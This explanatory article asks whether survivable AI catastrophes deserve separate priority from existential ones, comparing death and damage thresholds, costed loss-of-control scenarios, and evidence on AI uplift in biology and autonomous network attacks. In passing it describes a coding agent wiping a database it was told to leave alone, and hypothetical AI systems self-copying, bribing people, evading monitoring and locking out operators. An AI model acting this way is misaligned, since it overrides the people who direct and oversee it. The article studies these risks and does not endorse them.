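# Sub-existential AI catastrophes and whether they deserve separate priority

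## What is a sub-existential AI catastrophe?

A sub-existential AI catastrophe is a very large disaster that artificial intelligence causes or helps cause, but that leaves humanity alive and able to recover its long-term prospects. One example would be a pandemic that kills hundreds of millions of people, started by a virus whose makers relied on an AI system to design it. Another would be a runaway AI system that wrecks power grids and banks on several continents before engineers shut it down.

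A sub-existential AI catastrophe is an AI disaster that falls short of an existential catastrophe. An existential catastrophe is human extinction or any other permanent and drastic loss of humanity's long-term potential. Philosophers have worked on that concept for more than two decades, and it is the easiest starting point for defining a survivable AI disaster.

### The upper line

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the concept of existential risk its standard form in *Existential Risks* (2002), which sorts risks by scope (how many people are in danger) and intensity (how badly each would suffer). Scope runs from personal through local to global. Intensity is either "endurable", meaning that people can recover from the disaster or at least cope with it, or "terminal", meaning that it kills or irreversibly cripples them. For example, a car theft is personal and endurable, while a genocide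 is local and terminal. An existential risk is both global and terminal. Bostrom formally defines it as a risk whose outcome would "either annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential".

Bostrom revised the scheme in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), extending the scale of scope to include effects on future generations. Above "global", the revised chart adds harm to numerous generations and then harm to all or almost all future generations. A dark age that lasts three centuries therefore has a smaller scope than one that never ends. Grey and Segerie (2025) reprint the chart in their textbook chapter *The AI Risk Spectrum*.

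Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, defines an existential catastrophe more briefly, as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. As the forum post *Are existential risks just about humanity* points out, this includes the potential of our descendants, whatever species they belong to. In *The Precipice*, Ord (2020) distinguishes three ways of losing this potential: extinction, the unrecoverable collapse of civilisation, and unrecoverable dystopia, in which civilisation survives in a terrible form that nobody can change.

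Global catastrophic risk is a wider and looser term. *Extinction of the human species*, a review article, acknowledges that the term has no single precise definition but says it usually means a risk of serious damage to human well-being on a global scale. The category normally includes existential risks, since some global catastrophes would end in extinction. Sub-existential catastrophes are the most harmful of those that remain when existential ones are excluded. The lower threshold is a matter of convention (Grey and Segerie put it at roughly a tenth of the world's population).

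Writers use these terms inconsistently. Grey and Segerie reserve "catastrophic" for disasters that allow eventual recovery, which excludes extinction, whereas a "global catastrophic risk" in the ordinary sense can include it. The post *Venn diagrams of existential, global, and suffering catastrophes* tries to clarify with diagrams how the categories overlap.

### Severity and persistence

Bostrom's category of global, endurable risks includes moderate global warming, major recessions, a world war fought with conventional weapons, and a Nazi-style Reich that lasts ten years. He adds that "endurable" does not mean acceptable, and that such a Reich could be terminal for the groups it persecuted. Still, a recession and a decade of worldwide fascism fall into the same category because his intensity scale measures only whether recovery is possible, not how much people suffer in the meantime.

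We therefore need to ask how much harm a disaster does and whether that harm is permanent. Severity is how many people the disaster affects and how badly. Whether the harm is permanent depends a good deal on persistence, which is how hard it is to stop the disaster from continuing to do harm.

A catastrophe can be very severe without doing permanent damage. A pandemic that killed a tenth of humanity would be the deadliest event in history by number of deaths, but nine in ten people would remain, along with the farmland, the libraries and most of the skills. The closest precedent is the Black Death, which killed about a third of Europe. *Exaggerating the risks*, a series of posts critical of Ord's book, quotes his observation that civilisation in the plague-stricken regions faltered and then recovered.

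A catastrophe can also be permanent without killing anyone. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) describes a route by which people hand one consequential decision after another to automated systems, each time for a sensible reason, until they have no realistic way to take the decisions back. If this loss of influence is permanent and extensive enough to curtail humanity's future, the outcome is existential, even though humans may be numerous and prosperous. Conversely, billions of deaths would not amount to extinction if some people survived, so the death toll is a poor guide to whether a disaster is existential.

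Persistence is different from permanence. A virus that kills everyone stops doing harm when its last host dies, but the extinction it caused is permanent. An AI system that hides copies of itself on computers around the world and sabotages them for ten years is very persistent, but if people eventually remove every copy and rebuild, the catastrophe was sub-existential. Persistence matters because recovery is harder while the damage continues, and because harm can become permanent if nobody can ever stop it.

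### Why "recoverable" is a forecast

Calling a disaster recoverable just after it strikes is a prediction about the decades or centuries to come. In *Concepts of existential catastrophe* (2023), the philosopher Hilary Greaves considers a definition by outcome, on which an existential catastrophe is an event that in fact brings about the loss of a large fraction of the value of humanity's future. On this definition, nobody can be certain at the time whether an event is an existential catastrophe. Suppose a totalitarian regime takes over the world with the help of AI and looks very likely to last forever. An observer shortly afterwards would naturally call this an existential catastrophe, but would turn out to be wrong if the regime fell after thirty years.

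One of Greaves's cases, "Secret lock-in", shows the opposite error. A dictatorship takes over the world, a resistance movement forms, and people reasonably hope to see the regime fall within their lifetimes. But powerful AI technology has made the dictatorship permanent, and only its inner circle knows. Everyone else would reasonably conclude from the evidence they have that the takeover is a survivable disaster, but they would be wrong.

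An alternative is to define existential catastrophe by expectation. Simplifying Greaves's notation a little, an event C is an existential catastrophe if

$$E[V] - E_C[V] > \alpha \, (E[V] - E_X[V])$$

Here E[V] is the expected value of the world's future before the event, E_C[V] is the expected value if C happens, and E_X[V] is the expected value if humanity goes extinct immediately and painlessly. α stands for "a large fraction", which Greaves deliberately leaves vague. She suggests that either 90% or 50% would be reasonable.

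The choice of α matters a lot for borderline cases. A collapse with a 30% chance of recovery destroys 70% of the expected value at stake, assuming for simplicity that recovery would restore everything and failure would leave nothing. This collapse is an existential catastrophe if α is 50%, but not if α is 90%. With either threshold, humanity may recover from a disaster that counted as existential, or never recover from one that did not.

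A third approach classifies a catastrophe by what remains possible afterwards, which is the sense of "can still recover" in the definition of a sub-existential catastrophe. Greaves tentatively suggests that the best version of this approach is equivalent to the expected-value definition. The boundary is still vague. Ord counts a disaster as existential even if a remote chance of recovery remains, and he declines to say how remote. The distinction can still be useful, since people routinely act on forecasts, but a claim that a disaster is sub-existential should include a probability, or at least reasons.

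The same goes for claims of permanence. Sienicki and Sienicki say that neither a low estimated chance of recovery nor a failure to recover by some date shows that a collapse is irreversible. Anyone who claims permanence has to explain why restoration would remain impossible.

Their way of keeping the books is useful. Let p be the probability of an AI catastrophe on the scale of civilisation, and Q the probability that, given such a catastrophe, humanity avoids every existential outcome. Then:

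- the probability of a catastrophe that proves existential is p × (1 − Q);
- the probability of a catastrophe that does not is p × Q.

In a made-up example where p is 10% and Q is 80%, the existential branch has a probability of 2% and the survivable branch 8%. If Q rises to 90%, the existential branch halves to 1% and the survivable branch grows to 9%, although a catastrophe is just as likely as before. A separate term covers existential outcomes with no preceding catastrophe, such as the gradual handover of decisions described above, and changing Q does not affect it.

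### What has to recover

"Recovery" can mean at least three things, and a society might achieve one without the others. Sienicki and Sienicki distinguish between biological survival, the capacity of civilisation, and human agency, each with its own kind of recovery.

The simplest kind of recovery is population recovery, in which enough people survive to have children and the population grows again. It fails completely only if humanity goes extinct.

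Recovery of technology and institutions means that the survivors regain the ability to run a complex society, which includes producing food and power at scale, preserving knowledge, settling disputes and organising large projects. Recovery does not have to be quick or reproduce the institutions that existed before. Sienicki and Sienicki allow that this capacity could stay low for generations or even centuries while recovery remains possible. Such a collapse would still be sub-existential, despite the suffering of the people who lived through it. If the capacity never returned, it would be what Ord calls an unrecoverable collapse.

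Recovery of control over the future means that people can once more set society's direction, challenge decisions and change the arrangements they live under. Control can be lost temporarily and then regained, as in Bostrom's ten-year Reich. People who delegate work to machines but keep the power to revoke the arrangement have not lost control. Permanent loss of control is existential, whatever happens to the other two.

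This third kind of recovery is especially important for AI. Survivors of a plague have mostly recovered once they restore their numbers and their industry, because a plague has no goals to pursue afterwards. After an AI disaster, the factories could be running and the population growing while the system responsible still decided what the factories made. Statistics on births and output would look like recovery, but they would be little help in judging whether the catastrophe was existential.

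### Three ways AI comes into it

AI can contribute to such a disaster through misuse, misalignment or accidents. In misuse, people deliberately use an AI system to do harm, and the system may work exactly as designed. A misaligned system pursues goals its developers and users did not intend, so its behaviour can cause harm even when they mean well. Accidents result from a fault, a human mistake or an unforeseen interaction between complex systems; nobody intends the harm, and the AI need not be misaligned.

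The categories of AI risk overlap. Grey and Segerie treat accidents as an amplifier of other risks and keep a separate category for systemic risks, which arise from the way AI spreads through an economy or a political system without any single actor intending the result. The cause of a catastrophe also doesn't determine whether it is existential. Misuse could end in extinction, and a misaligned system could do enormous damage before being defeated.

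### The dispute

Do these survivable disasters need attention of their own, or does work on extinction and other existential outcomes already cover them?

One argument against giving sub-existential catastrophes separate priority is that they matter much less than existential ones. Bostrom granted that the world wars, the Black Death, AIDS and other past calamities were tragic for the people they struck, but called even the worst of them "mere ripples on the surface of the great sea of life" because they had not determined the long-term fate of the species. People who give great weight to the long-term future tend to find this persuasive. They can add that techniques for keeping a very capable AI system from seizing control should also stop weaker systems from causing lesser disasters.

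Critics think that separating existential from sub-existential catastrophes does harm. *Endgame Philosophy*, a chapter of the book *Calamity Theory*, argues that Bostrom sets the bar for an existential risk "incredibly and unnecessarily high", which puts planetary-scale disasters in a lower class. The two kinds of catastrophe also need different preparation. Existential catastrophes call for prevention because, as Grey and Segerie note, nobody gets to learn from the first one. After a disaster that people survive, they can respond, repair the damage and learn, but someone has to prepare for that work beforehand. Research aimed only at stopping the worst systems might never produce a plan for restarting a power grid, or for rebuilding a government while a hostile AI is still at large.

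## How many deaths or how much damage counts as a catastrophe?

A catastrophe is sub-existential only if humanity could recover from it. It must also be large enough to count as a catastrophe, and the thresholds in use range from about 50 deaths to a quarter of humanity. Researchers, AI companies and lawmakers chose these thresholds for different purposes, which partly explains the range. But they use similar words for them ("catastrophic", "severe", "systemic"), so the thresholds are easy to confuse.

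### Thresholds in the research literature

Bostrom and Cirkovic (2008), in *Global Catastrophic Risks*, set a deliberately vague threshold for a global catastrophe. A disaster that kills 10,000 people or does $10 billion of damage, such as a major earthquake, is too small. One that kills 10 million people or does $10 trillion of damage, such as an influenza pandemic, is large enough, even if some region of the world escapes unharmed. They left everything in between undecided and saw no need for a precise cut-off. Their book introduces readers to a wide range of dangers, from supervolcanoes to totalitarianism, so that people can compare them and not fixate on the one or two in the news. The vague threshold does little harm there because nobody has to use it to decide whether a particular disaster qualifies.

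Many events in history have killed more than 10 million people. Bostrom and Cirkovic's list, which they call very partial, includes the An Shi Rebellion in eighth-century China, the Black Death, the Taiping Rebellion, the Spanish flu, both world wars and the famine of the Great Leap Forward.

Two 2016 reports set a much higher threshold. The definition in *Global Catastrophic Risks 2016* (Cotton-Barratt, Farquhar and colleagues, 2016), as quoted by Gizmodo, covers events or processes that would kill about a tenth of the world's population "or have a comparable impact". In *Resetting the frame*, Rhodes, Baum and colleagues (2016) used almost the same test, the death of 10% of humanity or severe damage on a similar scale. They thought risks this large deserve attention for their potential damage alone, even if they seem unlikely.

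Very few past events pass the 10% test on deaths. A HuffPost article on the release of the first of these reports estimated that the 1918 flu killed as many as one person in twenty, while the Black Death and the sixth-century Plague of Justinian may each have killed closer to one in six. The flu is therefore a global catastrophe by the 2008 standard, but it meets the 2016 one only if its other effects count as "comparable".

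*Climate Endgame* (Kemp, Xu and colleagues, 2022) proposes a graded scale as part of a research agenda on worst-case climate change. It defines "global decimation risk" as the probability of losing 10% or more of the world's population, together with severe disruption of critical systems such as food, within a given timeframe of years or decades. "Global catastrophic risk" is defined the same way, but with a loss of 25%. An event that killed 15% of humanity would therefore be a global catastrophe under Cotton-Barratt and colleagues' definition but only a decimation on this scale.

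Kemp and colleagues found the usual definition of existential risk "deeply ambiguous" about humanity's long-term potential, so they wanted terms that scientists could use without first agreeing on what that potential is. They chose 10% to mark a loss with historical precedent and 25% for one without. They admit that the numbers are partly arbitrary and that illness, cultural loss and economic loss should count too. Kemp (2023) kept the same definitions in a book chapter on ecological crisis.

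### The numbers AI companies work with

AI companies use far lower thresholds to decide which models need extra safeguards. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, has two such thresholds.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's rules for testing dangerous capabilities and guarding against them, sets the higher threshold. It defines harm as "severe" if thousands of people die or are gravely injured, or if economic damage runs to hundreds of billions of dollars. OpenAI describes this as a high bar, meant to give the worst risks attention in proportion to their size. The company's other safety work also deals with lesser harms.

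On 18 August, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company was revising this framework. OpenAI was still applying it on 1 September 2026, when it announced in *Path to Astra* that its model Astra had reached the framework's "Critical" level for cybersecurity.

The lower threshold is in OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which covers risks that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths, or to $1 billion of property damage or losses, in a single incident. OpenAI (2026) published it on 28 May to explain how its practices fit new legal requirements, including California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. The company acknowledges that its two documents may define catastrophic risk differently. The legal threshold is at least twenty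 times lower than the company's own for deaths, and at least a hundred times lower for financial damage.

A company or legislature has good reason to choose a low number, because nobody who releases a model can know in advance how much harm it will cause. OpenAI sets its bar for severe harm at thousands of casualties, but warns in the same document that spreading the ability to create new biological threats could cause millions of deaths. A 50-death threshold makes the developer start work on such a danger early, without implying that 50 deaths and a pandemic are comparable disasters.

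### The thresholds side by side

The table converts each threshold between a number of people and a share of the population, assuming a world population of 8.3 billion. Ten percent of the population is 830 million people, and 10 million people are about 0.12%.

| Source | Term | Threshold in people | Equivalent today | Threshold in money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kemp and colleagues, 2022 | Global catastrophic risk | 25% of the population lost, with severe disruption of critical systems | about 2.1 billion | none |
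| Kemp and colleagues, 2022 | Global decimation risk | 10% lost, with severe disruption of critical systems | 830 million | none |
| Cotton-Barratt and colleagues, 2016 | Global catastrophic risk | about 10% killed, or a comparable impact | 830 million | none |
| Grey and Segerie, 2025 | Catastrophic risk | about 10% affected | 830 million | none |
| Bostrom and Cirkovic, 2008 | Clearly a global catastrophe | 10 million killed | 0.12% | $10 trillion |
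| Bostrom and Cirkovic, 2008 | Clearly not a global catastrophe | 10,000 killed | 0.00012% | $10 billion |
| OpenAI, *Preparedness Framework*, 2025 | Severe harm | thousands killed or gravely injured | roughly 0.00001% to 0.0001% | hundreds of billions of dollars |
| OpenAI, *Frontier Governance Framework*, 2026 | Systemic risk | more than 50 killed in a single incident | 0.0000006% | $1 billion |

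The 10% threshold is 16.6 million times as high as the 50-death threshold. Even OpenAI's higher threshold is low by the standards of the research literature. OpenAI would count an attack that killed 5,000 people as a severe harm, but that death toll is below the level at which Bostrom and Cirkovic start to consider the term "global catastrophe". OpenAI's financial threshold of hundreds of billions of dollars is higher by their standards, because it falls in the range where they leave the question undecided.

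Three of the rows use the figure 10%, but each applies it to something different. Suppose an engineered virus makes 900 million people seriously ill and kills 9 million of them. Grey and Segerie would call this catastrophic because it affects more than a tenth of humanity. The death toll is far below the 10% thresholds for deaths and just below Bostrom and Cirkovic's threshold of 10 million.

### When two people say "catastrophic"

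Suppose a regulator gives a 40% chance of an AI catastrophe within ten years, and a researcher gives 1%. They could have the same beliefs about the next ten years if the regulator means more than 50 deaths and the researcher means more than 830 million. If both said 5% with those definitions, the researcher would be far more worried.

There is one constraint on such estimates. Any event that crosses a high threshold has also crossed every lower one, so for a single event with D deaths

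$$P(D > 50) \ge P(D \ge 10\text{ million}) \ge P(D \ge 830\text{ million})$$

A disaster that meets a higher threshold also meets every lower one, so the higher threshold can't be more likely to be met. This doesn't determine how far apart the probabilities should be, so converting an estimate for one threshold into an estimate for another requires an assumption about how common disasters of each size are.

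The same confusion can affect how people interpret events. If an attacker uses an AI system to kill 60 people next year, observers will disagree about whether it was an AI catastrophe, and both sides will be right under their own definitions. Police and AI companies would learn a good deal from the investigation, but they would learn very little about how to feed the survivors of a disaster that had killed 830 million people.

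The difference in scale also matters for planning. Hospitals, courts and insurers can usually handle an incident with 50 deaths, and neighbouring regions can send help. If a tenth of humanity died, there might be no unaffected regions to send it. A company that complies with every rule on "catastrophic risk" may therefore have done nothing to prepare for a sub-existential catastrophe.

The upper end of Bostrom and Cirkovic's band, 10 million deaths, is a sensible starting threshold for a disaster "of very large scale". An event that deadly clearly matters globally, and humanity has recovered from several. The exact number is arbitrary, and a disaster with fewer deaths could still qualify if it did enough damage of other kinds.

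### What a death toll misses

Deaths are a natural measure because they can be compared across causes, such as a virus and a cyberattack, and people rarely dispute that they are bad. But a death toll leaves out most of what determines how a disaster turns out.

A threshold in deaths leaves out injuries. In terms of Bostrom's scope and intensity, it counts only the people harmed at one intensity. An AI-designed pathogen that permanently disabled 500 million people but killed few of them would fall far short of a threshold of 10% of the world's population killed. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* partly avoids this problem by counting grave injuries alongside deaths, although the fatality figure in the company's legal document does not include them.

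Counting everyone "affected", as Grey and Segerie do, is too broad. A payment network that failed for an afternoon could affect a tenth of humanity without doing most of them any lasting harm. A useful count would include only people whose harm exceeds some minimum level.

A death toll also doesn't show whether a disaster is still killing people. Suppose two disasters have each killed 200,000 people by the end of their first month. The first was a chemical attack planned with the help of an AI system, and police have arrested the attackers. In the second, an AI system has taken control of water and power plants in several countries, and nobody can shut it down. Only the second is still killing people. Anyone deciding where to send help would want to know whether the harm is continuing and who, if anyone, can stop it.

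OpenAI partly accounts for the persistence of a disaster through a separate category, loss of control, which it defines as people being unable to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. It sorts these models into tiers by what they can do, such as evading monitoring or acquiring resources against active countermeasures. The tiers measure how dangerous a model might be before a disaster, so they don't show how persistent a disaster already in progress is.

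Damage to institutions is the hardest loss to count. Bostrom and Cirkovic point out that for many kinds of destructive event, much of the damage comes from indirect effects on social order. Under a death threshold, those effects count only once they have killed people. If an AI-assisted attack destroyed the land registries, bank records and tax systems of thirty countries, the immediate death toll might be close to zero, but the governments could take decades to recover.

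Kemp and colleagues come closest to dealing with this because they require severe disruption of critical systems. But they require it in addition to the loss of life, so the attack on the thirty countries would still not qualify. They define societal collapse separately, without a casualty figure. It involves state failure or serious political fragmentation, along with a fast and lasting loss of capital and of the system's identity. That definition fits the problem better but is much harder to apply. There is no agreed unit of institutional damage, and OpenAI calls its approach to a related danger, the use of AI to manipulate elections and undermine democratic processes, "exploratory".

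The phrase "or have a comparable impact" in the 2016 definition can cover injuries, lasting harms and broken institutions. But the definition doesn't specify how much institutional damage is comparable to 830 million deaths, so two careful people could give very different answers. HuffPost's summary of the definition left out the phrase and mentioned only deaths.

### Money and population share

A threshold in money covers disasters that destroy a great deal but kill few people. Anyone who sets one alongside a death toll also implicitly chooses an exchange rate between money and deaths. Bostrom and Cirkovic's paired figures imply $1 million per death at both ends of their band. OpenAI's legal threshold implies $20 million per death, and its *Preparedness Framework* implies around $100 million if we take $100 billion for every thousand casualties.

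An event only has to meet the threshold for deaths or the one for damage, so these ratios determine which one it meets first and don't put a price on a human life. For example, a cyberattack that destroyed $2 billion of property and killed nobody would meet OpenAI's legal threshold and none of the others in the table.

Unlike a death count, a dollar total understates harm to poor people, because prices depend on wealth. A fire in one large data centre can cost more than a flood that ruins a million subsistence farmers. Inflation also lowers any fixed dollar threshold over time, so $10 trillion is a lower bar now than it was in 2008. A single total also does not distinguish financial losses that reverse within months from those that never do.

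Population share makes it easier to compare disasters across centuries. Grey and Segerie put deaths from the 1918 flu at 50 to 100 million, which may have been one person in twenty. A pandemic that killed the same share today would kill about 415 million people. The shock to each community might be similar, however, and the share is probably more informative than the total for judging whether a society can keep running.

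Measuring deaths as a share of the world's population doesn't account for where they occur. Ten million deaths are 0.12% of the world's population whether they are spread evenly across the world or all occur in one country. Spread evenly, they would leave every country with more than 99% of its people, but if they all occurred in a country of 10 million, they would kill everyone there.

### Harms that are too slow to count

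Some forecasting questions that use the 10% threshold add a time limit, typically five years. The limit makes it possible to settle the question by a known date and ties the deaths to a recognisable event, but it also excludes disasters that kill more slowly, however large.

If an AI-related breakdown of food and medical supplies killed 83 million people a year, or 1% of today's population, for fifteen years, about 1.2 billion people would die, well above the 10% threshold. But no five-year period would include more than 415 million deaths, or 5%, so the disaster would not count as a catastrophe under a definition that requires 10% to die within five years.

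A longer limit, such as the "years or decades" of Kemp and colleagues, would include this case but make the deaths harder to count. About 60 million people die in a normal year, which adds up to a tenth of today's population in about fourteen years. An analyst would therefore have to estimate how many people would have died anyway, and the longer the disaster lasts, the more that estimate depends on assumptions about what would have happened without it.

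Applying a threshold only to single incidents has a similar effect. If AI systems caused a thousand separate accidents with 40 deaths each, 40,000 people would die, but no accident would reach the 50-death threshold.

OpenAI applies a further test when it decides which capabilities to track most closely. The harm must be "instantaneous or irremediable", meaning that people feel it immediately or have no feasible way to remedy it. This is a reasonable way to set priorities, since a company can leave a slow, fixable problem until later, but it assumes that someone will notice the problem and act while it can still be fixed.

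## What disasters short of permanent ruin could AI cause?

Among published scenarios in which an AI system escapes human control, most of those detailed enough to cost leave humanity alive. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), working for the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, searched 130 works from universities, think tanks and government agencies for such scenarios. They kept those that explained in detail how an AI system could bring about the outcome and that fitted at least one of four prominent definitions of loss of control. That left 40, of which 12 were concrete enough for a financial cost to be estimated. Four of the 12 end in human extinction.

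These numbers reflect what researchers have written about, and Stix and colleagues did not estimate how likely any of it is. They also warn that extinction may be over-represented among the 12 because the loss is total and therefore unusually easy to quantify. They left out the gradual loss of human influence because its effects are too uncertain.

### Severity, persistence and cost

Stix and colleagues place each scenario on two axes, severity and persistence. Persistence covers how hard it is to stop the AI system from doing more damage and how hard it is to stop the process it has already set off. If an AI system released a virus, for example, people would have to stop both the system and the outbreak. Persistence does not include the difficulty of rebuilding afterward, which Stix and colleagues compare to standing dominoes back up after they have fallen.

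They then sort events into three degrees:

- **Deviation** causes some harm or inconvenience and is easy to contain. One real case is a coding system that wiped a company's database after its users had told it to change nothing.
- **Bounded loss of control** causes great damage and is difficult to contain, but people can do it, perhaps at great cost.
- **Strict loss of control** is as severe as possible and permanent. Extinction is the main example.

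An event counts as bounded loss of control, rather than deviation, if it costs about $1.4 billion or more but falls short of existential catastrophe. The lower threshold is adjusted for inflation from a 2011 US government risk assessment, which counted a cyberattack on data as a national-level event if it cost $1 billion or more. "Bounded" therefore covers a much wider range than "sub-existential catastrophe", as the costs of the individual scenarios show.

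| Scenario | Basis of the estimate | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|
| An AI system copies itself, steals money and uses it to bribe people | The scenario's own "billions of dollars" | $3 billion |
| An email assistant slowly makes people anxious and distrustful | Medical costs if 1% more American adults had an anxiety disorder | $6.3 billion a year |
| AI systems that manage power grids cause long blackouts | 5–15% of US and EU electricity demand unmet for three months | $2.3 trillion |
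| Military AI misreads Chinese manoeuvres and a conflict follows | Economic losses from a conflict over Taiwan | $5.5 trillion |
| A security system locks operators out of US infrastructure | Two hurricanes, scaled up to the whole country | $13.3 trillion |
| An AI system helps terrorists release biological weapons | COVID-19 | $14.4 trillion |
| People shut down an automated economy they have come to depend on | The first three years of the Great Depression | $16.7 trillion |
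| An AI system releases a highly lethal virus | 25–35% of humanity dead, at $50,000 per life | $120 trillion |
| Human extinction (four scenarios) | Average of total world wealth and an older estimate | $543.5 trillion |

Four of the eight bounded scenarios are global catastrophes by Bostrom and Cirkovic's test for damage, ignoring inflation, because each costs more than $10 trillion. The blackouts and the conflict fall in the range that Bostrom and Cirkovic left undecided, and the theft and the email assistant scenarios cause too little damage to qualify.

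The estimates are rough. The cost of the locked infrastructure ranges from $1.3 trillion to $25.4 trillion, depending on which hurricane is used as the model. The dollar value assigned to a life affects the estimates even more. At the $1 million per death that Bostrom and Cirkovic's figures imply, the pandemic in the table would cost at least $2,000 trillion, nearly four times the figure for extinction.

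The method has a more basic weakness. Stix and colleagues wanted one measure that was available for every scenario, so they used economic cost for severity and also for persistence. Their reasons are plausible taken one at a time: a disaster costs more if it harms more people, and it costs more if it lasts longer. But they entered the same dollar figure on both axes, converting it to a score with the formula

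$$\text{score} = 100 \times \frac{\log_{10}(\text{cost in dollars})}{\log_{10}(5.5 \times 10^{14})}$$

Every scenario therefore gets the same score for persistence as for severity. A virus that killed two billion people in a year and then died out would get the same scores as an AI system that did equal damage over forty years and was still running. They acknowledge in a note that the two measures are not always equivalent and invite others to find better ones. The logarithm also puts the worst outcomes close together. The pandemic that kills about a third of humanity scores 96 and extinction scores 100, while the $3 billion theft scores 64.

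The scores therefore don't show whether something is still working against the survivors. It makes more sense to ask, for each kind of disaster, what limits its size and whether an opponent remains active afterwards.

### An AI-assisted pandemic

To start a pandemic deliberately, someone has to choose a pathogen, obtain materials, make the pathogen in a laboratory, produce enough of it and release it. AI could help a human attacker with some of these steps, or a misaligned AI system could recruit people to carry them out.

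So far, AI has helped much more with computer-based biology than with laboratory work. Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026) found in their review, *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, that leading systems have beaten human experts on some digital biology tasks, but the need for hands-on laboratory skill remains a substantial barrier. In one study they cite, novices with AI assistance were 4.16 times more accurate on computer-based tasks than novices who had only the internet. They also note that nobody has published a study in which AI designed a new human pathogen from start to finish and experiments confirmed that it worked.

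Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, ran a randomised trial of whether chatbots help novices with laboratory work. They gave 153 people with very little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, access to a laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. The participants worked alone on five tasks that together imitate the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. Of the participants, 77 were randomly assigned to a group that could use the internet and the leading chatbots of mid-2025, with safety filters switched off, while the other 76 could use only the internet.

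The main measure was whether participants finished the three core tasks. Four of the 77 with AI (5.2%) and five of the 76 without it (6.6%) did, so the groups did not differ meaningfully. The AI group did better on growing cells, one of the core tasks, with a success rate of 68.8% against 55.3%, but this difference fell just short of statistical significance. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

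The trial could have missed a real benefit from AI. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it, but so few people succeeded that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. When they later pooled all the tasks, they estimated that AI made success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62, which includes both a slight hindrance and more than a doubling. The AI group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 steps they tracked.

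The trial was easier than a real attack in some ways, because participants didn't have to acquire materials, set up a laboratory or join the tasks into one project. But the models are now more than a year old, and novices are not the most worrying users. Chan and colleagues point out that an organised group can pool its members' skills, and that even a modest improvement could matter a lot to a state with specialist staff. In December 2025 the UK's Department for Science, Innovation & Technology announced in *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* that AI was helping non-experts succeed at laboratory work previously out of their reach. That claim is stronger than the trial supports and at least in tension with it, though a press release is weaker evidence than a randomised trial.

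Eric Xing, a professor of machine learning at Carnegie Mellon University who also has a PhD in microbiology, doubts that the physical steps are easy. In a CNN report carried by Scripps News, he compared building a pathogen to assembling Lego without instructions. The sequence, temperature and order all have to be right, and one misplaced piece makes the whole thing collapse. If it were easy, he says, drug design would be easy too. He adds that the blueprints of chemical weapons are already on the internet, and that we rarely see these weapons because laws and police control the supplies.

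Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI development, replied in the same report that scientists already ask AI systems which experiments to run, so a much more capable system could trick a scientist into building and releasing a virus. The scientist would have the lab skills that novices lack, but the virus would still have to work. Xing was also answering people who think AI could kill everyone. A pathogen would have to do far less to cause another COVID-19 than to cause extinction, so his objection is weaker against a survivable pandemic.

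The size of such a pandemic would depend on how easily the pathogen spread, how often it killed, and how quickly people could isolate themselves and produce a vaccine. If humans were responsible, the attacks would end once police caught the attackers, but an AI system that was still running could release a second virus while factories were producing the vaccine for the first. The $120 trillion scenario includes that possibility.

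### Attacks on power, water and hospitals

To black out a region, an attacker has to break into a network, take over its administrator accounts, and then reach the machines that control generators or pumps. An attacker can disable a hospital's records and appointment systems earlier in this sequence, before controlling any physical equipment. Most deaths would probably come later, as people went without clean water, heating or treatment.

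The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, builds simulated networks to test how far AI models can get in attacking them without human help. In April 2026, AISI reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had taken over a simulated corporate network called "The Last Ones" in 3 of 10 attempts (*Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*). The attack has 32 steps, and AISI thinks it would take a human expert about 20 hours. By May, a newer version of the model had succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts and had completed a second simulation, "Cooling Tower", in 3 of 10 (*How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*).

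"Cooling Tower" is more relevant to physical damage because it is a simulated seven-step attack on an industrial control system (Help Net Security, *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*, 2026). But both simulations began with the attacker already inside the network, and neither had human defenders.

AISI then spent five months building a harder network, "Zero Energy", with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reported in December that two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, beat it in every run they completed. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168. It succeeded in all 12 attempts, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, and AISI's chief executive said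 the institute had expected the network to hold out much longer.

This network was easier to attack than a well-run real one because no security team was watching it, AISI had switched off a standard Windows protection for technical reasons, and a configuration error gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. AISI had also disabled the models' safeguards against cyberattacks. The goal was to gain administrative control of some Windows systems, not to damage physical equipment such as a turbine. Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre said in Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* that the results did not prove AI could reliably compromise any hardened organisation or evade a capable security team. He also thought the simulated network might be more secure than many live ones. AISI calls the results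 "a floor, not a ceiling", as quoted in The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026).

The safeguards may not hold attackers back for long. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, trailed the best models by 6 to 10 months on AISI's cyber tests in 2025. AISI has since found that the gap has narrowed, but it cautions that this doesn't show whether open-weight models will match the most recent jumps in ability.

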